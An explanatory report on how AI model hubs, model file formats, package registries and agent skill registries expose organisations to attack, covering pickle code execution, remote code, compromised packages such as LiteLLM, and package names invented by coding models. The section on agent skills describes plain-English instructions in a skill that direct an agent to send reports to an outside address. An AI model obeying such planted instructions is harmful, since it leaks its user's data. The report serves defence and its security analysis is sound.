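# How AI models and the platforms that host them expose organisations to attack

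## What a model-hosting platform does and how attackers can reach its users

A model hub is a platform where people publish and download AI models and datasets, much as programmers share source code on GitHub. Each project is a repository, a set of files and the history of their changes. The most important files in a model repository contain the weights, the numbers a model learns during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) closed, and customers use them over the internet.

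Hugging Face is the best-known hub. Three French entrepreneurs founded it in New York in 2016, according to DW. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. Many of these repositories hold a converted or retrained copy of someone else's model, so there are fewer distinct models. The chip maker Nvidia, which wants to buy the company, says the platform also has 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications, more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 client companies.

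*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, by the security firm Pillar Security, lists two other sources of models: Ollama's registry and the private registries that companies keep for their own staff. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, and its registry is curated but still depends on community uploads. Private registries often take in models that first appeared on a public hub, so a company that downloads only from its internal registry may still be running a stranger's file from Hugging Face.

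Nvidia signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face on 2 September 2026 and confirmed the price, $12.93 billion, the next day. About $11.9 billion is for the stockholders and up to about $1 billion is to retain staff, according to Nvidia's securities filing, cited in International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. As of 4 December the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Nvidia has committed to keep uploads and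 downloads open and to go on supporting rival chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that the owner of a hub can learn which models are gaining users and which datasets its customers download, so anyone who uses the hub also places some trust in its owner.

### One company and the parties it trusts

Larkfield, an invented company, handles insurance claims. Its staff want a language model to summarise claim files, but its lawyers do not want those files sent to an outside AI provider, so Larkfield decides to run an open-weight model itself. One engineer sets it up in four steps. Each step adds to Larkfield's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can try to enter or influence a system.

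The engineer first downloads a repository from Hugging Face. The uploader is often someone who has converted the model into a smaller or more convenient form, rather than its original developer. Larkfield now trusts that uploader, anyone who has taken over the uploader's account, and Hugging Face itself, which could deliver something other than what the uploader put there.

How much harm the uploader can do depends partly on the file format. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads the file. Safetensors stores only weights and their description, and runs no code. Düzgün explains that its loader also rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, so nobody can hide extra data in it. GGUF, a single-file format for running models locally, is less strict. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of settings, a list of the blocks of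 weights, and the weights, in that order. Programs that run it read the parts the header points to and ignore everything else.

GGUF files also carry a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text a model receives. Whoever writes the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Repositories in the safetensors format usually have a template too, in a separate file, so the format keeps code out of the weights but doesn't prevent hidden instructions in the template. Some repositories also contain remote code, which is program files that a loading library downloads and runs, for example because the library does not yet support the model's unusual design. No format protects Larkfield from weights deliberately trained to give bad answers.

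The engineer would like provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what and how, but usually has just an account name and a download count. The count is weak evidence because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and one script can download a file many times.

The engineer next installs a library for running the model from PyPI, the public store of Python components, and some parts for a web page from npm, the JavaScript equivalent. Such stores are called package registries. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, and their dependencies in turn, so one installation can easily make Larkfield depend on dozens of maintainers the engineer could not name. A package generally runs with the permissions of whoever uses it, so its maintainer could make it read files, send them elsewhere or fetch other programs. Some organisations use a package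 mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores copies of public packages. A mirror allows security staff to hold back new releases for a few days, but without such a rule it will copy bad releases as well as good ones.

None of these people has to be dishonest for an attack to work, because an attacker who steals an honest maintainer's password can do everything the maintainer could. An attack that reaches its victim through a supplier's software, files or services is called a supply-chain attack. This includes attacks that use tampered model files as well as those that use tampered packages.

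Larkfield has no graphics processors, so the engineer rents some. The engineer puts the model and its packages into a container, a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares the host machine's operating system. The engineer will probably build the container on a ready-made base published by a third party, which adds that party to the list. The cloud provider runs the container in a cluster, a group of machines managed together to run containers, usually with software called Kubernetes. The provider controls the machines the container runs on and can usually read whatever passes through them, including claim files.

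Tenant isolation, the separation between customers who share the same hardware or service, should stop the provider's other customers from reading any of Larkfield's data. It can fail because containers on one machine depend on the same operating system, and a flaw there may let one customer reach another's data. Installing updates promptly closes known flaws but does not help against a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists when it is exploited. Larkfield can also use egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system may contact. A program that summarises documents needs to contact almost none of them once its files are in place, so a strict limit would cause little disruption and would make it harder for a thief to get the claim files out.

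Last, the engineer stores access tokens, secret strings that let a program act as a user or service. The container needs them to fetch the model, read claims from storage and write the summaries back. A service will normally accept a valid token from anyone, so Larkfield is trusting every person and program that can read the place where the tokens are stored: its own staff, the cloud provider, the site that hosts its source code if somebody has pasted a token into a file there, and the packages from the second step, which run in the same container. This makes the four steps riskier in combination. Code in a minor component can pick up the token that opens the insurance claims, even though the component's maintainer has no reason to see them. If the token also allows uploads to Hugging Face, the thief can publish under Larkfield's name and put anyone who downloads from Larkfield at risk.

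### What a hub does with an upload

Hugging Face processes the files it stores, so it takes on some of the danger that would otherwise fall mostly on the people who download them. Each dataset page shows the contents as a table, 100 rows at a time, with charts, a search box and a console for database queries, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio* documentation. To make this possible, the platform converts the first 5GB of every dataset to Parquet, a format suited to querying large tables, unless the uploader has already used it. Uploaders can influence this process through settings in the repository's README file, which determine, for example, which files the viewer treats as training data and which as test data.

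Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* describes the queue of jobs behind the page. Workers, which are processes that each perform one kind of job, take the jobs in turn. One job identifies the parts of a dataset, another extracts the first 100 rows, and another downloads the data, converts it to Parquet and publishes the resulting files on the hub. The server does this work in advance and stores the results so that it can respond to visitors quickly. Hugging Face's machines can therefore start processing a stranger's upload before anyone has looked at it.

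A dataset becomes dangerous to read when it includes its own code, or when the software that reads its settings treats part of them as code. In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data in this way is running other people's programs, and should protect the machines involved as they would those that automatically build and test code changes. Software teams isolate build machines because they know the code is unreviewed, but they tend to see data processing as routine. The argument seems right, and it applies especially to a hub, where any account holder can supply the data. Chizhik also acknowledges a case against a flat ban on such code, since researchers share it with their data so that others can repeat the same preparation steps.

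Workers also need credentials to fetch files from storage and write results back. Giving a worker one broad set of rights is easier than managing several narrow ones, but anyone who takes over the worker then gets all of those rights. This weakness played a part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

Besides hosting datasets, Hugging Face runs Spaces, which TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes as hosted applications or demos that let developers run models in the browser. It also offers DeepSite, an AI website builder that turns a plain-language description into a published site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. Visitors may assume that somebody has vetted such a site because it has a Hugging Face address. Companies can also deploy models through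 Hugging Face on a choice of clouds, in which case their questions and the model's answers pass through machines run by Hugging Face or one of its partners.

The platform handles some private data. Paying accounts can use the dataset viewer on private datasets. Users can also upload the session records of agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Hugging Face displays the tool calls and responses in those records, and some of the records very likely contain a password or an internal file name.

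### Channel, target and prize

Attackers can exploit this arrangement for three different purposes, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop the others.

In the first case, the attacker uses the platform to reach its users. The attacker publishes a model, dataset or application, or takes over an account that already has a following, and waits for people to download the files. The platform's own systems work as designed. The Next Web (2026) attributes such attacks to the "implicit trust" that developers place in shared repositories. That trust can rest on as little as an account name and a download count, as it did for the engineer at Larkfield. Scanning uploads and checking their provenance both help. It is hard to know how often users encounter malicious files. The November 2026 scan found five malicious models among its 3.27 million repositories, but it looked for particular tricks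 with GGUF files and chat templates, so the figure is not an estimate of the total.

An attacker may also try to break into the hub's own systems to reach private repositories, customers' tokens or internal data. Scanning files for users does not protect the hub if a file exploits the machine that processes it. The hub's protection then depends on how well it isolates such machines from its other systems and how little their credentials allow. A break-in can leave every public model untouched, but it can also lead to the first case on a much larger scale, because an intruder able to write to the hub's storage could alter files under the names of uploaders whom people rightly trust. Larkfield would then notice only if it had an independent check, such as a digital signature that the uploader had made beforehand with a key kept away from the hub.

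In the third case, the attacker wants computing power. Graphics processors are expensive to rent, and someone who controls another company's can mine cryptocurrency or run models at that company's expense. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists this as "Compute Hijacking", and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) cites the entry. Even a company with no interesting data is therefore worth attacking. Larkfield might first learn of such an attack from its monthly bill. Spending limits and alerts on unusual load are the obvious precautions, but they would not stop a thief who only copied the claim files. The same stolen token can be used for both attacks if it gives access to the storage and also allows its holder to start new machines.

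## Until 2023: model files that run code when loaded

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Python carries out these instructions when a program loads the file, and some of them call functions. Whoever made the file chose those functions, so anyone who loads a stranger's pickle lets the stranger run code on their computer.

Pickle works this way because objects in a program can be complicated. A model may contain dozens of layers, each with its own weights, and some of these parts need preparation before use. Pickle therefore lets programmers specify a function for rebuilding each type of object and the inputs to give it. When Python saves an object, it writes the function's name and the inputs into the file. When it loads the file, it looks up the function by name, calls it with those inputs and keeps whatever it returns.

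*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small, harmless library. The library defines a model that contains a tensor, which is a block of numbers such as a layer's weights. The tensor's recipe is to call a function that reads weights from a file, with the file's name as the input. A pickle of this model contains roughly these steps. Python finds the model type and creates an empty model. It then finds the weight-reading function and calls it with the file name to get the tensor. Finally, it attaches the tensor to the model and hands the model to the program.

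The format does not require the function to help rebuild a model. If the file names a function that deletes documents or passes commands to the operating system, Python will call it while loading the file, before the user has asked the model anything. The file can still produce a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

### Why machine learning adopted pickle

Python's developers warned against this use early on, telling programmers in the Python 3.1 documentation never to load pickled data "received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source". The current documentation describes the pickle module as "not secure". According to Kellas and colleagues, people have publicised the dangers since 2011. In *Pickle's nine flaws*, Batchelder put insecurity first in a list arranged roughly by importance, though he stopped short of telling people never to use the format.

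Machine learning developers adopted pickle because it was convenient. Most of them work in Python, which includes pickle. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, pickle is appealing because developers can store complex objects without writing a special format for them. PyTorch, the main library for building models, made pickle the default for saving weights.

The warning also mattered less at first, when researchers were reloading model files they had saved themselves, which is quite safe. With model hubs, people began loading strangers' files in the same way, but the software and tutorials changed little. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of openly available models used pickle by 2023.

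### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement that cannot carry instructions, and credits Nicolas Patry with developing it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which follows in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, its type of number and other details needed to read it. The rest of the file is raw numbers. A program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions to call a function.

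The loader checks that the declared tensors fill the file exactly. It also rejects headers larger than 100MB, so that a malicious file cannot tie up a computer with an enormous one.

Safetensors leaves out the model's architecture (the design that determines how the layers fit together) and every other kind of Python object, so the program that loads the file must get the architecture from somewhere else. Casey and colleagues suggest that this restriction may put some developers off. But developers also have a reason to switch that is unrelated to security. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that keeping the description separate from the numbers lets programs load models faster.

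Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI then ordered an outside audit of the safetensors library. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned two consultants to it from 20 to 24 March 2023, according to its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). They had the source code and documentation, and tested the library by reading the code and running it. Their report includes an appendix on polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, and another that reviews the fixes made afterwards. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that all three organisations would move towards using safetensors by default.

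Two people working for a week is a modest effort, but the library is small and does little, so they could probably examine most of what matters. They did not examine the many other programs that read safetensors files or the other contents of a model repository.

### Listing the functions a file imports

A new format did not make the pickle files already on the hub safe, so Hugging Face also began to scan them. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. The platform displays this list on the model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation. Matthieu Maitre started the scanner, Picklescan, and Hugging Face developed it further with Microsoft.

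The list is useful to people who can interpret it, but many users can't. Kellas and colleagues describe a model that finds names in English text, which was made with the flair library and downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner flagged some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to trace its operations by hand and then read flair's source code.

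Such warnings are common. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular, recent repositories: 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers treated all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their own tests, so every use of the most serious label in this sample was a false alarm. In the same tests, Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Users who see this many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

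A function's name often does not reveal what a file will do with it, and some functions that are useful to attackers also have legitimate uses in rebuilding a model. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a list of forbidden functions can never be complete because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. The firm's scanner, Fickling, instead uses a list of functions it considers safe and flags everything else. This avoids the gaps but raises far more false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it managed to scan.

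DITTO, the scanner those researchers built, also tracks how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. These are good results, although the researchers assembled the benchmark themselves. Meanwhile, attackers have learned to package files so that scanners miss the dangerous part.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch's developers limited what a pickle can do while it loads. With the `weights_only` setting, the loader runs only the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and a few basic types, and according to PyTorch's documentation, the file cannot import anything else. A malicious file then causes an error instead of running its code.

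The setting arrived in late 2022 with version 1.13, but users had to switch it on. In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning that the default would change, and in November 2024 it made restricted loading the default in its test builds. In its notice of that change, *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch cited a recent attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a demonstration of the danger. Ordinary users got the new default with version 2.6 in January 2025, more than two years after the option appeared. In the release announcement, PyTorch called the change an important security improvement but acknowledged that it would break existing programs.

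Kellas and colleagues measured how much the restricted loader would break. Of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models, they were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Users can permit extra functions, but they then have to judge which ones are safe.

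Some library maintainers, including flair's, avoid the problem by switching the protection off. Flair's models need functions outside PyTorch's list. Someone who loads a flair model with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch is therefore no safer than before, and may not know it. This seems a more serious weakness than the refusals, since a user who sees a refusal at least learns that something is unusual about the file.

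The restricted loader has also had flaws. PyTorch's developers fixed one, CVE-2025-32434, in version 2.6.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes another that affected versions before 2.10.0. A specially made file could corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on. Restricted loading still blocks the ordinary attack, but only current versions of PyTorch fix both flaws.

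### PickleBall and a separate policy for each library

A single list of permitted functions will always leave out functions that some libraries need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that works out a separate list for each library.

PickleBall starts with the library's source code and the type of model the user expects to load. If that type specifies a function for rebuilding it, PickleBall permits the function and examines the types of its inputs. Otherwise, it permits the type itself, then examines its variants and the types of everything it contains. It repeats this for each new type until none are left. The resulting policy has two lists, one of what a model file may import and one of what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

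PickleBall then replaces Python's usual pickle loader and enforces the policy. When a file contains an import that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because some files contain leftover records from training that aren't needed to run the model.

The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, using 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

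| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models it missed | Harmless models it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions in the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden actions | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. The gain came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always refused. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, for instance. It did worse with YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, loading 15 of 51 models, mainly because the model files and the library used different names for the same function. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it hardly slowed loading.

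PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but none had been designed to defeat it. Earlier scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the policy might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, but they know of no such attack. PickleBall also relies on the library it analyses being trustworthy, and the researchers had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

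### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues reported that, in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model and 21% relied on pickle alone. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion in about two years. Around 1.7 billion of those 2.1 billion downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures do not record which of the two files people loaded. The other 400 million or so are more worrying, because those repositories offered no safe alternative.

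Qin and colleagues found a much lower share in 2026. Of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models. The 2025 study counted popular repositories of any age and the 2026 study only new ones, so the difference does not show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. Together, the results suggest that most developers now choose another format for new models while many older pickle files stay in use. Even among the new repositories, one pickle model from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

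Safetensors has become the usual choice for large language models. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* called it a "de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models. But pickle can return when somebody adapts one of these models. Kellas and colleagues found retrained versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file containing the training settings. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the weights next to the safetensors one, so a careless user can load the pickle copy and lose the benefit of the newer format.

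### Remote code and the trust_remote_code setting

Hugging Face's Transformers library supplies the architecture that safetensors files leave out, but only if it already supports that architecture. For newer architectures, developers add Python files, known as remote code, to the model's repository. Without these files, every user would have to code the architecture themselves.

Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. This setting allows any Python code in the repository to run with the same access to files and passwords as any other program the user starts, although its name suggests a judgement about the model. Unless the user also specifies an exact version of the repository, the permission covers changes the uploader makes later, so an attacker who takes over the uploader's account could add malicious code.

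People mostly switch the setting on because the model will not load otherwise. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known model from a well-known company, which most users would probably not hesitate to load. The researchers also read more than 600 online discussions among developers. Many thought the setting only allowed the library to read a model's description, and some confused it with choosing a version. Others understood the risk and copied the files to edit them by hand, but then had to maintain the code themselves.

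Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of the custom models were for generating text. The researchers ran several analysis tools on the code that could execute during loading. One, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the repositories, but more than three-quarters of its warnings concerned a minor programming habit. A search for known malware patterns turned up mostly harmless file types. The study gives no sign of widespread malicious code, but it does show how many uploaders could add some.

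The defences against pickle do little here. Siddiq and colleagues ran Picklescan and other scanners that check uploads to Hugging Face, and these reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, since they mainly examine model files. Hugging Face displays a warning about remote code, but none of the five platforms in the study fully isolated such code while a model loaded. The maintainers of OpenMMLab, a small collection of image models, review every contribution, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for two million. Since version 2.11.0, PyTorch's own hub has by default asked users to confirm before it runs code from a repository they have not trusted (*pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes).

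Asking users for consent to run a repository's code protects them only if the software checks their answer first. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to the user's disk before checking the consent setting. Rapid7 described a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let the code run even with the setting off.

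If the engineer at Larkfield chooses a safetensors model, loading the weights will not run any code. The engineer would still need to check any Python files in the repository, the settings that can point the library to them, and the chat template before letting the model read a claim.

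## From December 2022: compromised packages in AI software

Loading a safetensors model runs no code from the file, but most of the code in the program that loads it comes from package registries. Each package lists the other packages it needs and the versions it accepts, such as "version 2 or later". The installer looks up each one, usually picks the newest version that fits, reads that package's own list and continues until nothing is missing. If a package needs six others and each of those needs four more, one command installs up to 31 packages. Two people who run the same command a day apart can get different code, because any package's maintainers may have published a new version in between.

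The easiest way into this chain is to publish a package whose name resembles a popular one and wait for somebody to mistype. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the registry still arrives as new packages, either lookalikes or ones that the attacker persuades people to install. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff cannot examine each one. Lookalikes depend on a mistake by the victim, but in the four cases that follow, the victims had asked for the right software.

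### PyTorch's nightly build, December 2022

PyTorch publishes a test build every night for developers who want unreleased features. In 2022 the Linux version needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. Python's standard installer, pip, gave priority to the public registry, PyPI, when both registries had a package of the same name. Nobody had registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so an outsider did, and from 25 December pip downloaded the outsider's package along with the genuine nightly build. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* calls this technique dependency confusion.

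The package collected the user's name, the keys for logging in to other machines, up to 1,000 files from the home folder, and the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep access tokens. According to PyTorch, it sent this data out in encrypted address lookups. Egress controls that cover only ordinary web traffic could easily miss this. The malicious program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing.

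PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, about five days after it appeared. The stable releases were safe. PyTorch did not publish how many people had installed the nightly build. The uploader claimed that they meant no harm and had deleted the data, but Wiz points out that nobody had verified this.

PyTorch renamed the component pytorch-triton and reserved the new name on PyPI with a dummy package. Any company with private packages can also reserve their names on PyPI, or configure its installer to take those packages only from the private registry.

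### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes an image recognition library that had almost 60 million downloads, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The project used GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds packages from source code on GitHub and can publish them to PyPI. On 4 December, this process produced a release containing a downloader for a cryptocurrency miner.

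The attacker got in through a previously reported weakness in the build instructions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attack targeted the build cache, which stores files so that the service needn't recreate them each time. The build then added the attacker's code to an otherwise genuine package, so someone reviewing the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

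Users still noticed the compromise. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, describes one report that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub and another that processors were running at 100%. The attacker then published two more malicious releases using an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that the four versions were available for a total of over 12 hours. The 60 million figure counts downloads of the library in general, so it gives little indication of how many people received one of those four.

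PyPI removed the versions and began working on ways to detect tokens that a project no longer uses. The victims were fairly lucky that the attacker used a miner, which slows a computer noticeably, because the same access would have let the attacker copy tokens quietly.

### Shai-Hulud, from September 2025

In September 2025 a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud began moving through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for access tokens. If it found one that allowed publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's own packages and released new versions of them. Anyone who installed those versions could then pass it on. The worm also posted the secrets it found in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could collect them.

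Each infected package stayed up until somebody found and removed it, so no single figure describes how long the worm was live. The American cybersecurity agency CISA put the first wave at more than 500 packages. The worm returned that November, and Socket, the security firm that publishes Gooding's reports, counted 834 compromised packages in a later outbreak. These counts do not show how many victims there were, because some packages have millions of users and others almost none.

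GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that matched the malware. It also announced that it would withdraw npm's older, long-lived tokens and require a second proof of identity from people publishing from their own computers. Those changes address how the worm spread, which depended on finding working tokens.

A week before the first wave, an attacker compromised far more popular software. A maintainer of chalk, debug and other small npm packages entered his login details on a fake npm website, and the attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages. The security firm Aikido estimated that those packages had more than two billion weekly downloads in total. That figure is a poor measure of the harm, because the malicious versions were available for only a couple of hours and their code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

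### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Companies that use it typically give it their access tokens for those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves.

The attack began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build process automatically ran the newest version of Trivy, so when attackers compromised Trivy, their code ran inside LiteLLM's build. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, acknowledge that this alone should not have let anyone publish LiteLLM. But all the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived tokens for PyPI and other services, so Trivy could read all of those tokens even though it didn't need them.

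The attackers published version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both stole credentials, and the attackers had registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's to receive the stolen data, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it, according to Willison (2026). Integrity360 reports that the malware was discovered because it started copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then worked out what had happened.

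Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say about 40 minutes. PyPI says that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and that the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI controls the downloads and has the logs.

People and automated systems downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. As with model downloads on Hugging Face, the download count doesn't measure the number of victims.

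METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, relaying LiteLLM's own notice, reports that users of the official container were not affected because it specifies exact versions. LiteLLM replaced its tokens, paused releases and began running tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. It published a clean version through the rebuilt process on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

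LiteLLM was one target of a longer campaign, which Datadog Security Labs traces through Trivy, npm, the internal GitHub account of Aqua Security (which makes Trivy) and the security firm Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. On 27 March the campaign also hit telnyx, a package for telephone services, and the compromised package stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Each theft could supply the tokens for another, so the attackers did not need a worm that spread unaided.

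### Package names invented by coding models

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to make up can publish malware under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The victim makes no typing mistake and may have no real package in mind to compare the name with.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names in the code against lists from PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million package names in the output, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The commercial models invented at least 5.2% of their packages on average and the open ones 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different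 names.

An attacker needs an invented package name that the model will repeat. The researchers therefore took a sample of prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name every time, while in 39% it never repeated the name. An attacker could find usable names by asking a model common programming questions and recording the invented names it repeats.

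Bar Lanyado, then at the security firm Lasso, tried part of this in a harmless form. He noticed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which was not the correct name for Hugging Face's command-line tool, and uploaded an empty package under that name. In 2024 he reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for a research project by the Chinese company Alibaba also recommended the package. Once a name appears in documentation, people can install the package without using a coding model.

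The USENIX study tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages probably overstate how often today's best models invent package names. Agents can also look up a package before they install it, but that lookup alone is a weak safeguard because it succeeds once an attacker has registered the name. Checking the package's age, its publisher and whether its source code has a credible history is more useful. Agents that install packages without asking create a new problem, because no developer gets the chance to notice an odd name, as one might when copying a command from a chat window.

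### Registries of agent add-ons

Agents now have their own registries. ClawHub, for example, distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. OpenClaw can have access to its user's email, files and passwords, so a malicious skill may reach much more data than a malicious component of a web page would.

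In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills (12%) among the 2,857 it had checked on ClawHub. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Many came with instructions to first install a supposedly required program, which stole passwords. The 12% rate should not be applied to agent add-ons in general, because it came from an early registry that one group had flooded. OpenClaw's developers responded by having the skills scanned by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

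Scanning for malicious code covers only part of the danger, because a skill can also do harm through instructions in plain English. An instruction to send a copy of each report to an outside address contains no code, and in another skill it might be what the user wants, so detecting the harmful case would require working out what the skill is for.

Companies are starting to handle these add-ons as they handle packages. From July 2026, Artifactory, a widely used package mirror, could store agents' skills, plugins and prompts, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. Security staff can approve add-ons there before anybody uses them. It also puts one more kind of file on a server that already handles packages and Hugging Face models.

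### Package mirrors and the Artifactory flaws

A package mirror lets security staff hold back new releases. It also speeds up installation and keeps work going when the public registry is down. But everyone in the company then gets software from the same machine, and that machine is usually allowed to contact the internet when other machines are not.

An attacker who can poison the cache, meaning alter the stored copies, reaches all of those people at once. Larkfield's engineer, the system that builds its website and the container that reads its insurance claims might all request the right version of the right package and get the attacker's copy. The copy on PyPI would be clean, so the researchers who examine PyPI for malware would find nothing, and nobody outside the company would raise an alarm. If the mirror also stores models, the attacker might be able to replace those too.

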